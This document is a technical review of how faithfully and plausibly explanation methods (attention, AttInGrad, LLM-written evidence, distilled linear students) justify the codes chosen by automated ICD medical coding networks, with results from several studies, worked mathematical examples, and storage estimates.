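| Codes only | AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Codes and marked evidence | Attention | 42.2 ± 3.7 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Codes and marked evidence | Input-times-gradient | 32.0 ± 1.4 | 7.3 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Codes and marked evidence | AttInGrad | 43.0 ± 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

AttInGrad matches the marks about as well as attention trained on them. This is useful because marking text is expensive and every new version of the codes needs new marks. Some marks are still needed, because Edin and colleagues used 60 marked summaries to help choose the cut-off for highlighting a token, as Beckh and colleagues point out. But the two methods are just as close on a measure without a cut-off. The five highest-scoring tokens contain 44.9% of the marked tokens with AttInGrad and 45.3% with the trained attention.

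Training on the marks raised the F1 of attention by 5.6 points but that of input-times-gradient by only 0.4. If the network had learned to rely on better evidence, both should have improved. Edin and colleagues suspect that the extra training mostly corrects the attention weights and does little to change how the network uses the text.

LIME was also tested on one of the ten networks, where its local linear surrogate scored an F1 of 36.1, compared with 38.3 for attention and 39.9 for AttInGrad. It needed about 45 minutes on a powerful graphics processor to explain a single summary, which is too slow for routine coding. The comparison did not include a distilled linear student.

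#### What deletion adds

To measure comprehensiveness, Edin and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked tokens with a mask symbol one after another, up to 100, and averaged the relative fall in the code's probability over all steps. To measure sufficiency, they masked everything except the 100 highest-ranked tokens, then masked those too, starting with the lowest-ranked, and again averaged the fall. A random ranking scored 0.03 on comprehensiveness and 0.92 on sufficiency.

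Attention did far better than chance on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so its weights carry information about what this network uses. Masking the tokens that attention ranked highest cut the probability by 82% on average, more than masking those ranked highest by input-times-gradient. But when only the top-ranked tokens were kept, the prediction dropped more with attention's ranking than with the gradient ranking (0.29 against 0.17), so attention must have given low ranks to some text that the network needed. Serrano and Smith had found gradients to be the better guide overall, whereas here each method is better on one measure. AttInGrad has the highest comprehensiveness and falls between the other two on sufficiency.

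### Weight on punctuation

Attention often gave high weights to tokens with no letters or digits, such as brackets, asterisks and line breaks. These make up 32.2% of the tokens in the test summaries but only 5.8% of the tokens in the marked evidence. Runs with more of them among the top five tokens tended to match the marked evidence less well and have lower comprehensiveness, and both correlations were strong.

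Edin and colleagues think that the transformer stores information about the surrounding text at these positions and that the last attention layer then collects it. Training does not discourage this, because the penalty for a wrong code is the same wherever the network keeps the information. A large weight on a line break could then accurately reflect the last step without showing a coder which words mattered.

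This explanation is likely but unproven. The same pattern could arise if the network assigned leftover attention weight to positions that hardly affect the output. Multiplying each weight by what its position contributes to the score, as in the formula for CAML, would help distinguish these two explanations.

Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised the F1 of attention from 36.5 (36.6 in the main results) to 40.2. AttInGrad rose from 41.5 to 42.4, and input-times-gradient barely changed. So a filter that takes one line of code closes more than half of the gap between plain attention and AttInGrad. The filter makes the highlights more plausible by moving them to the next-highest-scoring tokens, but it can't recover the words whose information ended up at the line break.

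### One hospital, one seed

The ten networks assigned codes almost equally well, with a micro F1 of 0.677 and a standard deviation of 0.003 on the MDACE test summaries. The quality of their attention highlights varied far more, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. If the highlight scores are normally distributed, two randomly chosen runs differ by about 6 points on average, which is as much as the gain from training on marked evidence.

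A hospital installs a single network, not the average of ten, and replaces it when the codes or the records change. The new version could be as accurate as the old one but have noticeably worse highlights, which a test of accuracy would not reveal. A good evaluation of one version's highlights is therefore weak evidence about the next version's. Annotated records from the hospital would show whether the highlights had become worse, but few hospitals have any. Counting how often punctuation appears among the top tokens takes almost no effort and, based on these results, should catch the worst cases.

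It is uncertain how much attention's results vary between training runs. When Edin and colleagues trained ten networks without the MDACE summaries and tested them on 242 summaries instead of 61, the standard deviation for attention was 2.7 points. Occasional bad runs seem to cause much of the variation, and ten runs are too few to show how often they occur. Gradient scores varied less in both experiments but matched the marks less well.

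Beckh and colleagues found that, across 50 of these networks, a code was more likely to be missed when the method highlighted only a few words for it. They had expected correct predictions to come with short, precise evidence. A hospital could treat a small number of highlighted words as another warning sign.

### Why one study reports 9% and another 80%

Li and colleagues judged PLM-ICD's attention much more harshly. They built a set of 150 marked summaries from MIMIC-IV, with ICD-10 codes. Their annotators saw the recorded codes and marked all the text that supported each one, including drugs and indirect remarks. This produced 36 marks per summary, compared with 14 in MDACE.

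The annotators had medical degrees but were not described as professional coders, and some of their marks are questionable. For example, they marked "aspirin" and "Plavix" as evidence for long-term use of anticoagulants, but these are antiplatelet drugs and have codes of their own. A second annotator repeated part of the work on 13 summaries, and the two annotators' marks overlapped with a token F1 of only 53, so no method can be expected to score much higher.

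Attention did fairly well in the deletion test. Keeping only the 200 most attended tokens, 11% to 16% of the text, reduced PLM-ICD's precision among its top-ranked codes by about 10% when it had 50 codes to choose from and 25% with the full set, so those tokens contained most of what the network needed. But they matched the human annotations with an F1 of only 8.8, compared with 37.3 for passages selected by Gemini 2 Flash, a general-purpose language model from Google. Li and colleagues conclude that the attention highlights do not align with human explanations.

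The choice of 200 tokens largely determines that result. Over the 64 summaries in this comparison, PLM-ICD highlighted 120,777 tokens after removing repeats, while the annotators had marked 10,269. Even if the highlights had included every marked token, the F1 would have been

$$\frac{2 \times 10{,}269}{120{,}777 + 10{,}269} = 15.7\%,$$

less than half of Gemini's score. The actual highlights contained 56.4% of the marked tokens, not far below Gemini's 61.9%. Gemini was still much better at pinpointing evidence, since it highlighted less than a sixth as much text. In a separate comparison restricted to 50 codes, cutting the highlight from 200 tokens to 50 raised the F1 of attention from 5.6 to 12.2.

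The rule would have produced even lower scores on MDACE, where the precision and recall of the top five tokens imply that an average code has about 3.6 marked tokens. A 200-token highlight containing all of them would have an F1 of about 3.5. Edin and colleagues got an F1 of 36.6 because they chose the cut-off that worked best on marked validation summaries, which kept the highlights short.

At the other extreme, Beckh and colleagues describe the overlap with MDACE as high. They tested a single network, trained on annotated evidence and chosen from ten for its explanation scores, and used AttInGrad instead of plain attention. At least one highlighted token was correct for about 80% of the codes. Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also used AttInGrad, but they scored only correctly predicted codes and accepted the right words wherever they occurred in the summary. The wording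 matched an annotation exactly in 65.4% of cases, and there was no overlap in 5.4%.

| Study | Highlights | Records | Codes scored | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 200 most attended tokens | MIMIC-IV | All recorded codes | Token F1, ignoring position | 8.8 |
| Edin and colleagues | Attention above a tuned cut-off, average of ten seeds | MDACE | All recorded codes | Token F1 | 36.6 |
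| Douglas and colleagues | AttInGrad above a tuned cut-off | MDACE | Correctly predicted codes | Exact wording, ignoring position | 65.4% |
| Beckh and colleagues | AttInGrad above a tuned cut-off, best seed | MDACE | All recorded codes | At least one correct token | About 80% |

These results are compatible. The measure used by Beckh and colleagues is the most relevant for a coder who only needs to find the right part of a long summary, because one correct token may be enough. Token F1 is more relevant for a coder who wants to read only a short snippet. Scoring only the predicted codes is also reasonable, because a coder never sees a snippet for a code the network missed. In the experiments by Edin and colleagues, plain attention had an F1 of 39.6 on codes the network predicted correctly and 27.7 on those it missed.

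None of the four figures covers wrongly predicted codes, since nobody marked evidence for codes that the coders had not assigned. A convincing snippet does the most harm when the code is wrong. Douglas and colleagues examined 200 wrongly predicted codes, using a version of their system that first reduces the summary to its medical terms. The highlighted text fully supported the wrong code in 45% of cases. Coders may have overlooked some of these codes, in which case the snippet is helpful. Otherwise, a coder who trusted it would approve an error.

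A faithful method also scores lower against the marks when the network uses unusual evidence. Beckh and colleagues found "acyclovir" highlighted for shingles and "ACE", a class of blood-pressure drug, highlighted for hypertension. If the network relied on these drugs, a method that hid them would score higher against the marks but explain the network less well.

### Evidence written by language models

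Gemini's passages scored highest in the comparison by Li and colleagues, but they don't explain PLM-ICD's predictions. The researchers gave Gemini the summary, a recorded code and the code's description, and asked it for the related text. Gemini never received PLM-ICD's prediction or any of its internal data, so it would have returned the same passages if PLM-ICD had predicted the code from a ward heading or had not predicted it at all.

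Part of Gemini's score also depends on matching the annotators' habits. When Li and colleagues added marked examples from five summaries to the prompt, Gemini's token F1 for hypertension rose from 32.2 to 66.4. Gemini had already found nearly all the marked words without them, and it improved by leaving out text the annotators would not have marked.

*From Documents to Spans* uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to make the prediction itself. The model reads a document, writes out a supporting passage and then writes the code. It was trained first on about 200,000 short passages paired with codes, and then on 248 full documents with marked evidence. On MDACE, with roughly 70,000 ICD-10 codes to choose from, it reached a micro F1 of 0.572, compared with 0.548 for PLM-ICD. It copied 98.9% of its passages word for word from the document, and its evidence overlapped at least partly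 with 74.5% of the human-marked passages.

The same model writes the evidence and then the code, and writing the evidence first seems to improve the coding. In a smaller experiment that used only the full documents, training the model to write evidence before each code raised micro F1 from 0.368 to 0.439. This gain does not establish that the passage is the reason for the code.

The model's code may not depend on the passage it writes as evidence, even when that passage matches what coders marked, because the model still has the whole document available when it writes the code. Suppose the model predicts pneumonia because of an antibiotic in the medication list. It was trained to write the kind of passage that coders mark, so it may write "consolidation in the left lower lobe" and then the code it would have given anyway. The passage would match the human mark perfectly. Overlap scores measure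 agreement with coders, so they would be the same whether or not the code depended on the passage.

One could test whether the code depends on the written passage by replacing that passage with an unrelated one before the model writes the code. If the code stays the same, the passage was not needed. Deleting the passage from the document and rerunning the model would instead test whether the prediction depends on that part of the record.

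Li and colleagues also trained a model to tag passages with codes, using Gemini's selections as examples, and took the tagged codes as its predictions. The model therefore cannot assign a code without tagging a passage. Its token F1 against the human marks was 27.0, compared with 12.0 for PLM-ICD's 50 most attended tokens. On the 50 most common codes, its micro F1 was almost as high as PLM-ICD's (0.678 against 0.682), but its macro F1 was much lower (0.535 against 0.611). A coder knows which tagged passage a code came from, but it is still unclear which words lead the model to tag that passage.

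### Deletion scores belong to a model

Overlap with human annotations can't show which explanation is more faithful. Deletion scores can help, but only when both methods explain the same network, because scores from different networks are not comparable.

A summary might contain two phrases that support a code. Model A gives the code a probability of 0.9 when both are present, 0.5 with one and 0.1 with neither. Model B gives 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 otherwise. A perfect explanation of either model would rank the two phrases at the top. But the comprehensiveness of a one-phrase snippet, which is the drop in the model's output when that phrase is deleted, is 0.4 for A and 0 for B, and no other choice of phrase could raise B's score.

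Edin and colleagues examined this problem in *Normalized AOPC*, and they also warn in the coding study that such scores are unsuitable for comparing models. Yet they report that sufficiency was twice as high, and so twice as bad, for attention in networks trained on marked evidence as for AttInGrad in networks trained by another method. Part of that difference must come from the networks, because training on marked evidence made sufficiency worse for all three ways of scoring tokens, as the first table shows. These scores support a comparison of attention with AttInGrad only within one kind of network.

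The same caution applies to the three networks that Li and colleagues tested. Deleting the most attended tokens hurt PLM-ICD less than it hurt LAAT, a recurrent network with label-wise attention. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's earlier training helps it find relevant information in the remaining text. If so, its low comprehensiveness reflects the network's robustness and is weak evidence about the quality of its attention weights.

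A teacher and its linear student are an extreme case of two different models. The student's score is a sum, so deleting a set of words lowers it by exactly the sum of their coefficients. For any number of distinct words, deleting those with the largest coefficients lowers the score the most. The student's ranking is therefore perfect by construction when tested on the student, and no attention network could be expected to match it. This advantage can also vanish for an equally irrelevant reason. If the student records only whether a word is present, deleting one of two mentions of "pneumonia" doesn't change its score.

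### A fair test

Deleting both snippets from the teacher's input avoids this problem, because both results in each pair then come from the same network, patient and code. Neither distillation study ran this test.

The attention snippets should come from the same network that the student copied, unlike in the study by Kim and colleagues. The test should include every code the teacher assigns, even where the student disagrees, because a coder needs an explanation for all of them. The two snippets should be equally long, and deleting a random passage of the same length should serve as a control, because any cut damages a document.

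Measuring the change in log-odds would be better than measuring the change in probability, because a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks negligible as a probability but cuts the odds by a factor of about ten. To handle repeated mentions, one could keep deleting each method's next-best snippet until the teacher no longer assigns the code, and count the deletions. Giving the teacher only the snippets would show whether they are enough to support the prediction. Since attention varies so much between seeds, the experiment should cover several teachers, each with its own student.

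In the tooth decay example, the test would delete "right heart catheterization" and "dental extractions" separately. If deleting the heart phrase lowered RAC's output for tooth decay much more than a random deletion did, the network would have relied on that phrase. If only the deletion of "dental extractions" had that effect, the network would have relied on the same words as a coder.

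## What a linear student keeps of its teacher

A deletion test would show whether the words the student relies on affect the teacher's output, but not how much of a teacher any bag-of-words model could copy. A network with two inputs is enough to show the limits of what such a model can copy.

Suppose that a note either mentions pneumonia ($x_1 = 1$) or does not ($x_1 = 0$), and either contains a negation that would apply to it ($x_2 = 1$) or does not ($x_2 = 0$). Each has a probability of one half, and the two are independent. The teacher assigns the pneumonia code when the note mentions the disease without negating it, so its output is $x_1(1-x_2)$. The linear student with the smallest squared error is

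$$g = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2.$$

Each coefficient is the change in the teacher's average output when that input goes from 0 to 1. Half of the notes that mention pneumonia get the code and none of the others do, so the coefficient of $x_1$ is 1/2.

| Mentions pneumonia | Contains the negation | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | -0.25 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0.75 |
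| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |

The student is off by 1/4 in every row, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the teacher's output is 3/16, so the student reproduces 2/3 of that variance (R² = 2/3). Yet with a cut-off of 0.5, the student's decisions all match the teacher's, so its F1 against the teacher is 1.

The missing third affects the explanation. Mentioning pneumonia raises the teacher's output by 1 if there is no negation and by 0 if there is one. The student has only the average, so "pneumonia" has a coefficient of 0.5 whether a note affirms or denies the disease. If other words in a note that denies pneumonia pushed the score above the cut-off, the snippet could be the sentence that rules the disease out.

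Fitting the student to log-odds would not raise R² here. If the teacher gives probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 instead of 1 and 0, the log-odds are 3.9 and -3.9. These are the same two levels spaced further apart, so R² is still 2/3.

A linear student may capture none of its teacher's behaviour. Suppose a network assigns a code for a one-sided hernia when a note contains "left" or "right" but not both, a rule known as exclusive-or. If each word again occurs independently in half of the notes, half of the notes with "left" get the code, as do half of those without it, and the same is true of "right". Both coefficients are therefore 0, the student outputs 0.5 for every note, and R² is 0. But the teacher depends entirely on these two words, and removing either one from a note would always change its decision. Wood-Doughty and colleagues acknowledge that some networks may have no faithful linear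 student, and exclusive-or is a simple example.

A real bag-of-words student does worse than the one in the table because it has no input that means "pneumonia is negated". It has an input for the word "no", but that word occurs in almost every discharge summary ("no fever", "no known allergies"), so it provides almost no information about pneumonia. Without $x_2$, the best student predicts 0 for notes that don't mention pneumonia and 0.5 for those that do, whether they affirm or deny it. R² falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

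The student can recover some of the loss through other words. If affirmed cases also tend to mention "consolidation" or an antibiotic, those words will get positive coefficients and the student will match the teacher more closely. This happens even if the teacher ignores those words, as in the metformin example.

The student could also have an input for each pair of words. With the product $x_1x_2$ as a third input, the teacher is exactly linear ($x_1 - x_1x_2$) and R² is 1. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs. Including only pairs of adjacent words would catch "no pneumonia" but miss "no evidence of pneumonia".

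### Measuring how linear a network is

The R² in these examples is what Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, calls the linearity score of a network. With $f$ for the network's output and $g$ for the linear model that fits it best,

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{E[(f-g)^2]}{\text{Var}(f)}.$$

A score of 1 means a linear model reproduces the network exactly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than a constant. The score describes the network, not the data, because a network can learn a nearly linear function from data with a strongly nonlinear pattern, and the reverse can also happen.

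Eshbaugh trained a network on each of three datasets and compared it with two linear models: a student fitted to the network's outputs and a baseline fitted to the true values. The next table covers the first two datasets, and its last three columns give R² against the true values.

| Data | Linearity score | Network | Direct linear model | Linear student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve, $x\sin x$ plus noise | -0.01 | 0.98 | -0.01 | -0.01 |
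| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The artificial curve is a check that the score behaves sensibly. It is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat, and neither linear model can predict anything.

On the insurance data, the student reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's predictions, which most people would call high fidelity. But it predicts actual costs less well than the direct linear model, which has the same form, so high fidelity to an accurate network does not guarantee an accurate student. The network's advantage over a linear model must lie in the part of its behaviour that the student did not copy.

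The third dataset covers California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on homes in the middle 80% of the income range and tested it on that range and on the lowest and highest 10%. The errors below are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Homes | Linearity score | Network's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
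| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The student matches the network equally well at middle and top incomes, but it is much less accurate than the network in the middle and more accurate at the top. This is probably because the network's curve bends in the wrong direction beyond the incomes it was trained on, while the error of the student's straight line grows more slowly. The student's advantage at the top is less certain than the other two gaps, because the reported uncertainty in the network's error there (0.069) is almost as large as the difference (0.086).

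The low-income row shows that the student's coefficients describe little of what the network does in the cheapest neighbourhoods. Someone who measured fidelity only on typical homes would get 0.65 and might trust the coefficients everywhere. A hospital could have the same problem with a ward or patient group that is rare in its records.

The coding studies did not report linearity scores, but their correlations set an upper limit, because R² cannot exceed the square of the Pearson correlation. The three students of Wood-Doughty and colleagues had correlations of 0.498, 0.519 and 0.539 with their teachers, so R² was at most 0.25, 0.27 and 0.29. These limits may be too low, because the students learned logarithms of probabilities, and the correlations would understate the match if they were calculated on the plain probabilities.

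### Why no linear student beats the best linear fit

The insurance student's poor showing against the direct linear model has a mathematical reason. Let $y$ be the true value and $b$ the linear model with the smallest expected squared error on $y$. Let $g$ be any other linear model, such as a student. Then

$$E(y-g)^2 = E(y-b)^2 + 2E[(y-b)(b-g)] + E(b-g)^2.$$

The middle term is zero. If the error $y-b$ were correlated with any linear combination of the inputs, adding a little of that combination to $b$ would reduce the error, and $b$ would not have been the best fit. Since $b-g$ is itself a linear combination of the inputs (plus a constant), the product averages to zero, which leaves

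$$E(y-g)^2 = E(y-b)^2 + E(b-g)^2.$$

A student's error is therefore the best linear model's error plus the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The student cannot do better than $b$, and it matches $b$ only if the two are the same model.

To check this on the pneumonia example, suppose the correct answer is $x_1(1-x_2)$ but a flawed teacher ignores negation and outputs $x_1$. Its student also outputs $x_1$ and is wrong on the quarter of notes that deny pneumonia, so its mean squared error is 1/4. The best linear fit to the correct answers has an error of 1/16, and the mean squared difference between the student and that fit is 3/16. These add up to the student's error of 1/4.

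Even a perfect teacher, one that outputs the true probability of the code given the text, would not improve a linear student if data were unlimited. The best linear fit to its output would be identical to the best linear fit to the labels, because the labels differ from the true probabilities only by noise that no function of the text can predict, and such noise does not affect the best fit.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the size of the gap in the insurance data. The difference $b-g$ is the best linear fit to the network's errors, $y-f$. According to the table, its average square is 0.33 - 0.22 = 0.11 of the variance in costs, and the network's total squared error is 0.13. Adding this linear fit to the network would therefore remove about 85% of its squared error and raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. It is hard to believe that a linear correction could improve the network so much. A small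 test set or an imperfect fit probably lowered the student's score. The student should score no higher than the direct model, as it did here, but a gap of 11 points is probably not typical.

### How a student can still win

The equation holds for unlimited data and squared error. Real comparisons differ from those conditions in ways that can favour the student, so the equation is consistent with the coding experiments, where students beat logistic regression on several measures.

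Noise in the labels matters most. A code is either present or absent, so the label is a crude signal of how likely it was. If a word occurs in 25 summaries, each with a 20% chance of having a certain code, the observed share will typically miss 20% by about 8 points. A good teacher gives each summary a probability near 20%, and a student can learn the right value almost exactly from those probabilities. The teacher learned from the same noisy labels, but it pooled information from many words and codes.

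*A Systematic Literature Review of Automated ICD Coding and Classification Systems* (2021) describes a study that found that different coders recorded similar cases differently in MIMIC-III. A teacher trained on such records can average out disagreements between coders, but it cannot correct a habit they shared, such as leaving out a common secondary diagnosis, and its student will learn the same omission.

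Rare codes should benefit most from distillation. A logistic regression for a code with three patients has three positive examples among 47,724 summaries. A network such as RAC can use what it learned from related codes, and its student gets a graded target for every summary. This may partly explain why RAC's student had a macro F1 several times that of logistic regression.

A teacher can also label documents that no coder has seen. A hospital with a million uncoded notes could train a student on all of them, whereas a direct model can learn only from coded notes. Both distillation studies appear to have used only the coded MIMIC-III summaries, so nobody knows how much uncoded notes would improve medical coding.

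Which model scores better can also depend on the measure. Suppose that 45% of the notes that mention pneumonia have the code, and that no other word helps the linear model predict it. The best linear fit gives all of these notes a score of 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, it never assigns the code, so its F1 is 0. A student that gives them 0.55 has a larger squared error but assigns the code to all of them, for an F1 of 0.62. This is one way DR-CAML's student could beat logistic regression on F1 but lose to it on the accuracy of the top eight codes.

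The training loss also matters. Logistic regression minimises log loss rather than squared error, and log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. With unlimited data, no linear student could beat logistic regression on log loss, but either model could score higher on F1 or AUC.

### Was the baseline too weak?

A student can also outperform a baseline because little effort went into tuning the baseline. The logistic regression in both distillation studies comes from the CAML paper. Mullenbach and colleagues describe an automated search for the best settings of CAML and the other neural networks, but they mention no such search for logistic regression. The logistic regression's micro F1 of 0.272 became the standard figure for a linear model on the full set of MIMIC-III codes.

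The support vector machine that Kim and Ganapathi list, with a micro F1 of 0.441, is a stronger baseline. Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, trace what is evidently the same figure to a 2019 paper by Xie and colleagues. The machine used 10,000 single words, weighted by tf-idf, and the ICD hierarchy, in which "chronic meningitis" is a branch of "meningitis of unspecified cause". Tf-idf counts how often a word occurs in a document and gives less weight to words that occur in many documents. Vu and colleagues do not say whether each classifier was linear.

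RAC's student is only slightly ahead of this stronger baseline, and the students of DR-CAML and HAN are far behind it. But the baseline is more complex than a list of coefficients for each code. If it selects a branch before selecting a code, a reader needs the coefficients at each level to see why it assigned the code.

What made it better is also unclear. On the older MIMIC-II database, Vu and colleagues list a hierarchical support vector machine at 0.293, slightly below logistic regression at 0.314. *Multi-Label Classification of Patient Notes a Case Study on ICD Code Assignment* (2017) reports that support vector machines with no hierarchy, one for each code, did better than earlier hierarchical ones, partly because the text was carefully split into words. With codes shortened to their first three digits, these classifiers came second on MIMIC-III, 3.2% behind a recurrent network with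 attention. Other linear baselines did much worse. One study in the 2021 literature review found an F1 of 0.532 for logistic regression and 0.696 for a recurrent network on the ten most common codes.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *Linear Classifier* that a few simple adjustments can improve a linear model. They trained linear support vector machines on collections of legal texts, using tf-idf weights for single words, and tried two remedies for rare labels. The first gives each label its own cut-off by adding a separate constant to its score, chosen by testing on held-out parts of the training data. The second penalizes mistakes on positive examples more heavily during training.

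| Data and model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases, plain linear | 0.640 | 0.531 |
| European human rights cases, separate cut-offs | 0.686 | 0.649 |
| European human rights cases, BERT | 0.712 | 0.636 |
| EU laws, plain linear | 0.720 | 0.554 |
| EU laws, separate cut-offs | 0.747 | 0.627 |
| EU laws, BERT | 0.714 | 0.572 |

The BERT scores come from an earlier benchmark that Lin and colleagues reexamined. With the same words and type of model, separate cut-offs raised the linear model's macro F1 by 12 points on the human rights cases and by 7 on the EU laws. The adjusted model then had a higher macro F1 than BERT on both datasets. If a student beat only the plain linear model, and by a few points, that would therefore not be evidence that distillation helped.

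The gains may not carry over fully to medical coding. These datasets all have far fewer than 8,922 labels, and a code with three patients has too few examples to set a reliable cut-off, though common codes have plenty. Separate constants could also change which codes rank in the top eight. No published study appears to have compared a distilled student on MIMIC-III with a linear model adjusted in this way. A fair comparison would adjust the student in the same way.

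### One student for each case

All these limits apply to a single set of coefficients used for every document. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that adjust to each case, lists several ways a single set of coefficients can mislead when the data contain distinct groups. It may follow the largest group and ignore the others, or describe an average case that does not exist. If a word raises the score by 2 in surgical notes and lowers it by 2 in an equal number of medical notes, its overall coefficient may be 0, which is wrong for both. A trend in the data as a whole can also be the reverse of the trend within every group.

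One remedy is to fit a new linear model for each case. *Interpretable AI with local distillation* (Craig, Huang and Panigrahi, 2026) uses a teacher to decide which past cases should count. Each local model is fitted to real cases and their true outcomes, so the teacher is not the only source of targets. LIME instead fits its local model to altered copies of one document.

The method first checks whether the teacher predicts better than an ordinary linear model. It estimates both models' squared error on held-out parts of the training data and divides the linear model's error by the teacher's. If this ratio, $\mu$, is 1 or less, the teacher is no better, and the method uses the ordinary linear model for every case.

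Otherwise, it gives each training case $j$ a weight that depends on how close the teacher's prediction for it is to the teacher's prediction for the new case $x^*$:

$$S_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(\phi(x_j)-\phi(x^*))^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\phi$ is the teacher's prediction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its predictions over the training data, and the weights sum to 1. A training case with the same prediction as the new case gets the largest weight. A case one standard deviation away gets 37% of that weight, and a case two standard deviations away gets 2%. Each training case's prediction comes from a version of the teacher that did not use that case, unless the teacher does not use the training data at all.

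The student's coefficients $\beta$ then minimise

$$\frac12\sum_j S_j\,(y_j - x_j\cdot\beta)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}\,(\phi(x^*) - x^*\cdot\beta)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1.$$

The first term fits the true outcomes of similar cases. The second, the anchor, treats the teacher's prediction for the new case as one extra observation and pulls the student towards it. The last is the L1 penalty, whose strength λ is set once for all cases. Craig and colleagues also allow other penalties. $n_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_j S_j^2$ is the effective number of training cases. It is 100 if 100 cases share the weight equally, and lower if a few dominate. The anchor is therefore stronger when the teacher is much better than the linear model, and when there are few similar cases.

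#### Fuel economy and 17 other tests

Craig and colleagues illustrate the method by predicting the fuel economy of cars from eight features, such as weight and model year. The teacher was TabPFN, a large network pretrained for tabular data. With 235 training cars, the linear model's estimated error was 12.81 and the teacher's was 6.31, so $\mu$ was 2.03. The effective number of similar cars ranged from 39 to 172, with a median of 141. At the median, the anchor has a weight of $2.03/\sqrt{141} = 0.17$, compared with 1 for all the training cars together, so it counts for about as much as 24 typical cars.

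On 157 new cars, the squared error was 10.81 for a single linear model, 5.25 for the teacher and 5.59 for the local students. The students achieved 94% of the teacher's improvement over the single model, even though each of their predictions is still a weighted sum that anyone can check. This is consistent with the equation earlier in this section, because that equation applies to one linear model for all cases, and here every car has its own.

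The coefficients also differed across cars. The number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient, and engine displacement helped only for some cars. The single linear model gave both features a coefficient of zero.

The results were similar on 17 standard datasets with 159 to 4,177 cases and 5 to 51 features. With TabPFN as the teacher, local students beat a single linear model on every dataset, by a median of 0.11 in R². They recovered a median of 94% of the teacher's improvement over the linear model (between 72% and 104%), and came within 0.02 of the teacher's R² on 14 of the 17. Craig and colleagues also tried the weights and the anchor separately, but using both was best or tied for best on nearly every dataset.

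A bag of words has far more than 51 features, so a further test on gene activity is more relevant to text. The task was to predict the activity of one breast cancer gene from 17,322 others, with only 321 patients for training. The error was 0.189 for a single linear model, 0.150 for the teacher and 0.148 for the local students. But a typical local model used 94 genes, and when Craig and colleagues refitted each model 100 times with a little random noise added, typically only 15 genes appeared in more than 90% of the refits. Most of the genes that a reader might take as reasons for the prediction could therefore be replaced after small changes.

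#### What the local coefficients mean

An accurate local prediction does not guarantee that the coefficients are right. Craig and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which they knew the true effect of each feature in each case. For two of the three features that mattered, the fitted coefficients correlated fairly well with the true ones (0.63 to 0.79). For the third, the correlation was only 0.14 to 0.34.

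The cause is that the method treats two cases as similar if the teacher predicts similar outcomes for them, even when the reasons for those predictions differ. The third feature's effect varied among cases with similar predictions, so each local model returned roughly an average effect.

Diagnosis codes could make this problem worse. In the pneumonia example, the notes most similar to one that affirms pneumonia also affirm it. All of them mention pneumonia and none negates it, so the local model has very little variation from which to learn the effect of the word or its negation. It could predict the code correctly while giving "pneumonia" a coefficient near zero.

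Local students partly answer Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another. The coefficients shown to the reader produced the prediction, so they can't be inconsistent with it. But the teacher selected the similar cases and supplied the anchor, and how it did so remains hidden. If the teacher rates a patient as high-risk because of a heading on the form, the local student will learn from other high-risk patients and be pulled towards a high prediction. Its coefficients may then give weight to symptoms that happen to be common among those patients.

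#### The price of local students

Once a global student is trained, a hospital could delete the teacher and the training records and keep only the coefficients. A local student is fitted only when a new case arrives, which requires the teacher's prediction for that case and the training cases with their outcomes. For medical coding, the running system would have to keep tens of thousands of patients' records, under the same privacy rules as any other medical data. It would also have to fit a separate model for each code to be explained in each new summary.

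All the published tests predict a single number from tabular data, and none uses long documents. Rare codes would be particularly difficult because most summaries have a tiny predicted probability for any given code, so a summary with a high one may have only a few close neighbours. If the effective number of similar cases falls to 4 and $\mu$ is 2, the anchor has a weight of $2/\sqrt4 = 1$, as much as all the training cases combined. The local student's prediction would then come largely from the teacher's answer, and its coefficients would be based on the records of about four patients.

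## Storage, memory and speed for 8,922 codes

The practical advantage of a global student is that a hospital can run it without the network it was distilled from. Kim and colleagues list small size among its advantages and expect it to help in production, but they report no file size, memory use or running time for either of their methods. Wood-Doughty and colleagues say only that each student has about 50,000 coefficients and takes minutes to train on one processor.

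Each of those students covers one code, so the total depends on how many codes a hospital uses. The example here is a hospital that uses all 8,922 codes and has summaries like those in MIMIC-III. Figures below without a named source study are calculated from published dimensions, not measured.

### Storing the coefficients

Stored as 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, the 2.5 million coefficients of the students for 50 codes take up 10 MB. Students for 8,922 codes have 446 million coefficients and take up about 1.8 GB, if the file includes the coefficients that are zero.

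The networks are much smaller than that. *ICD Coding from Clinical Text Using Multi-Filter Residual Convolutional Neural Network* (Li and Yu, 2019) reports 11.9 million parameters for its network, MultiResCNN, which extends CAML with filters of several widths. *Medical Code Assignment with Gated Convolution and Note-Code Interaction* (2020) lists 113.8 million for ClinicalBERT, a transformer pretrained on clinical notes. Kim and Ganapathi give no count for RAC, but its dimensions imply about 23 million with a 50,000-word vocabulary, once the network has converted the code titles into fixed vectors.

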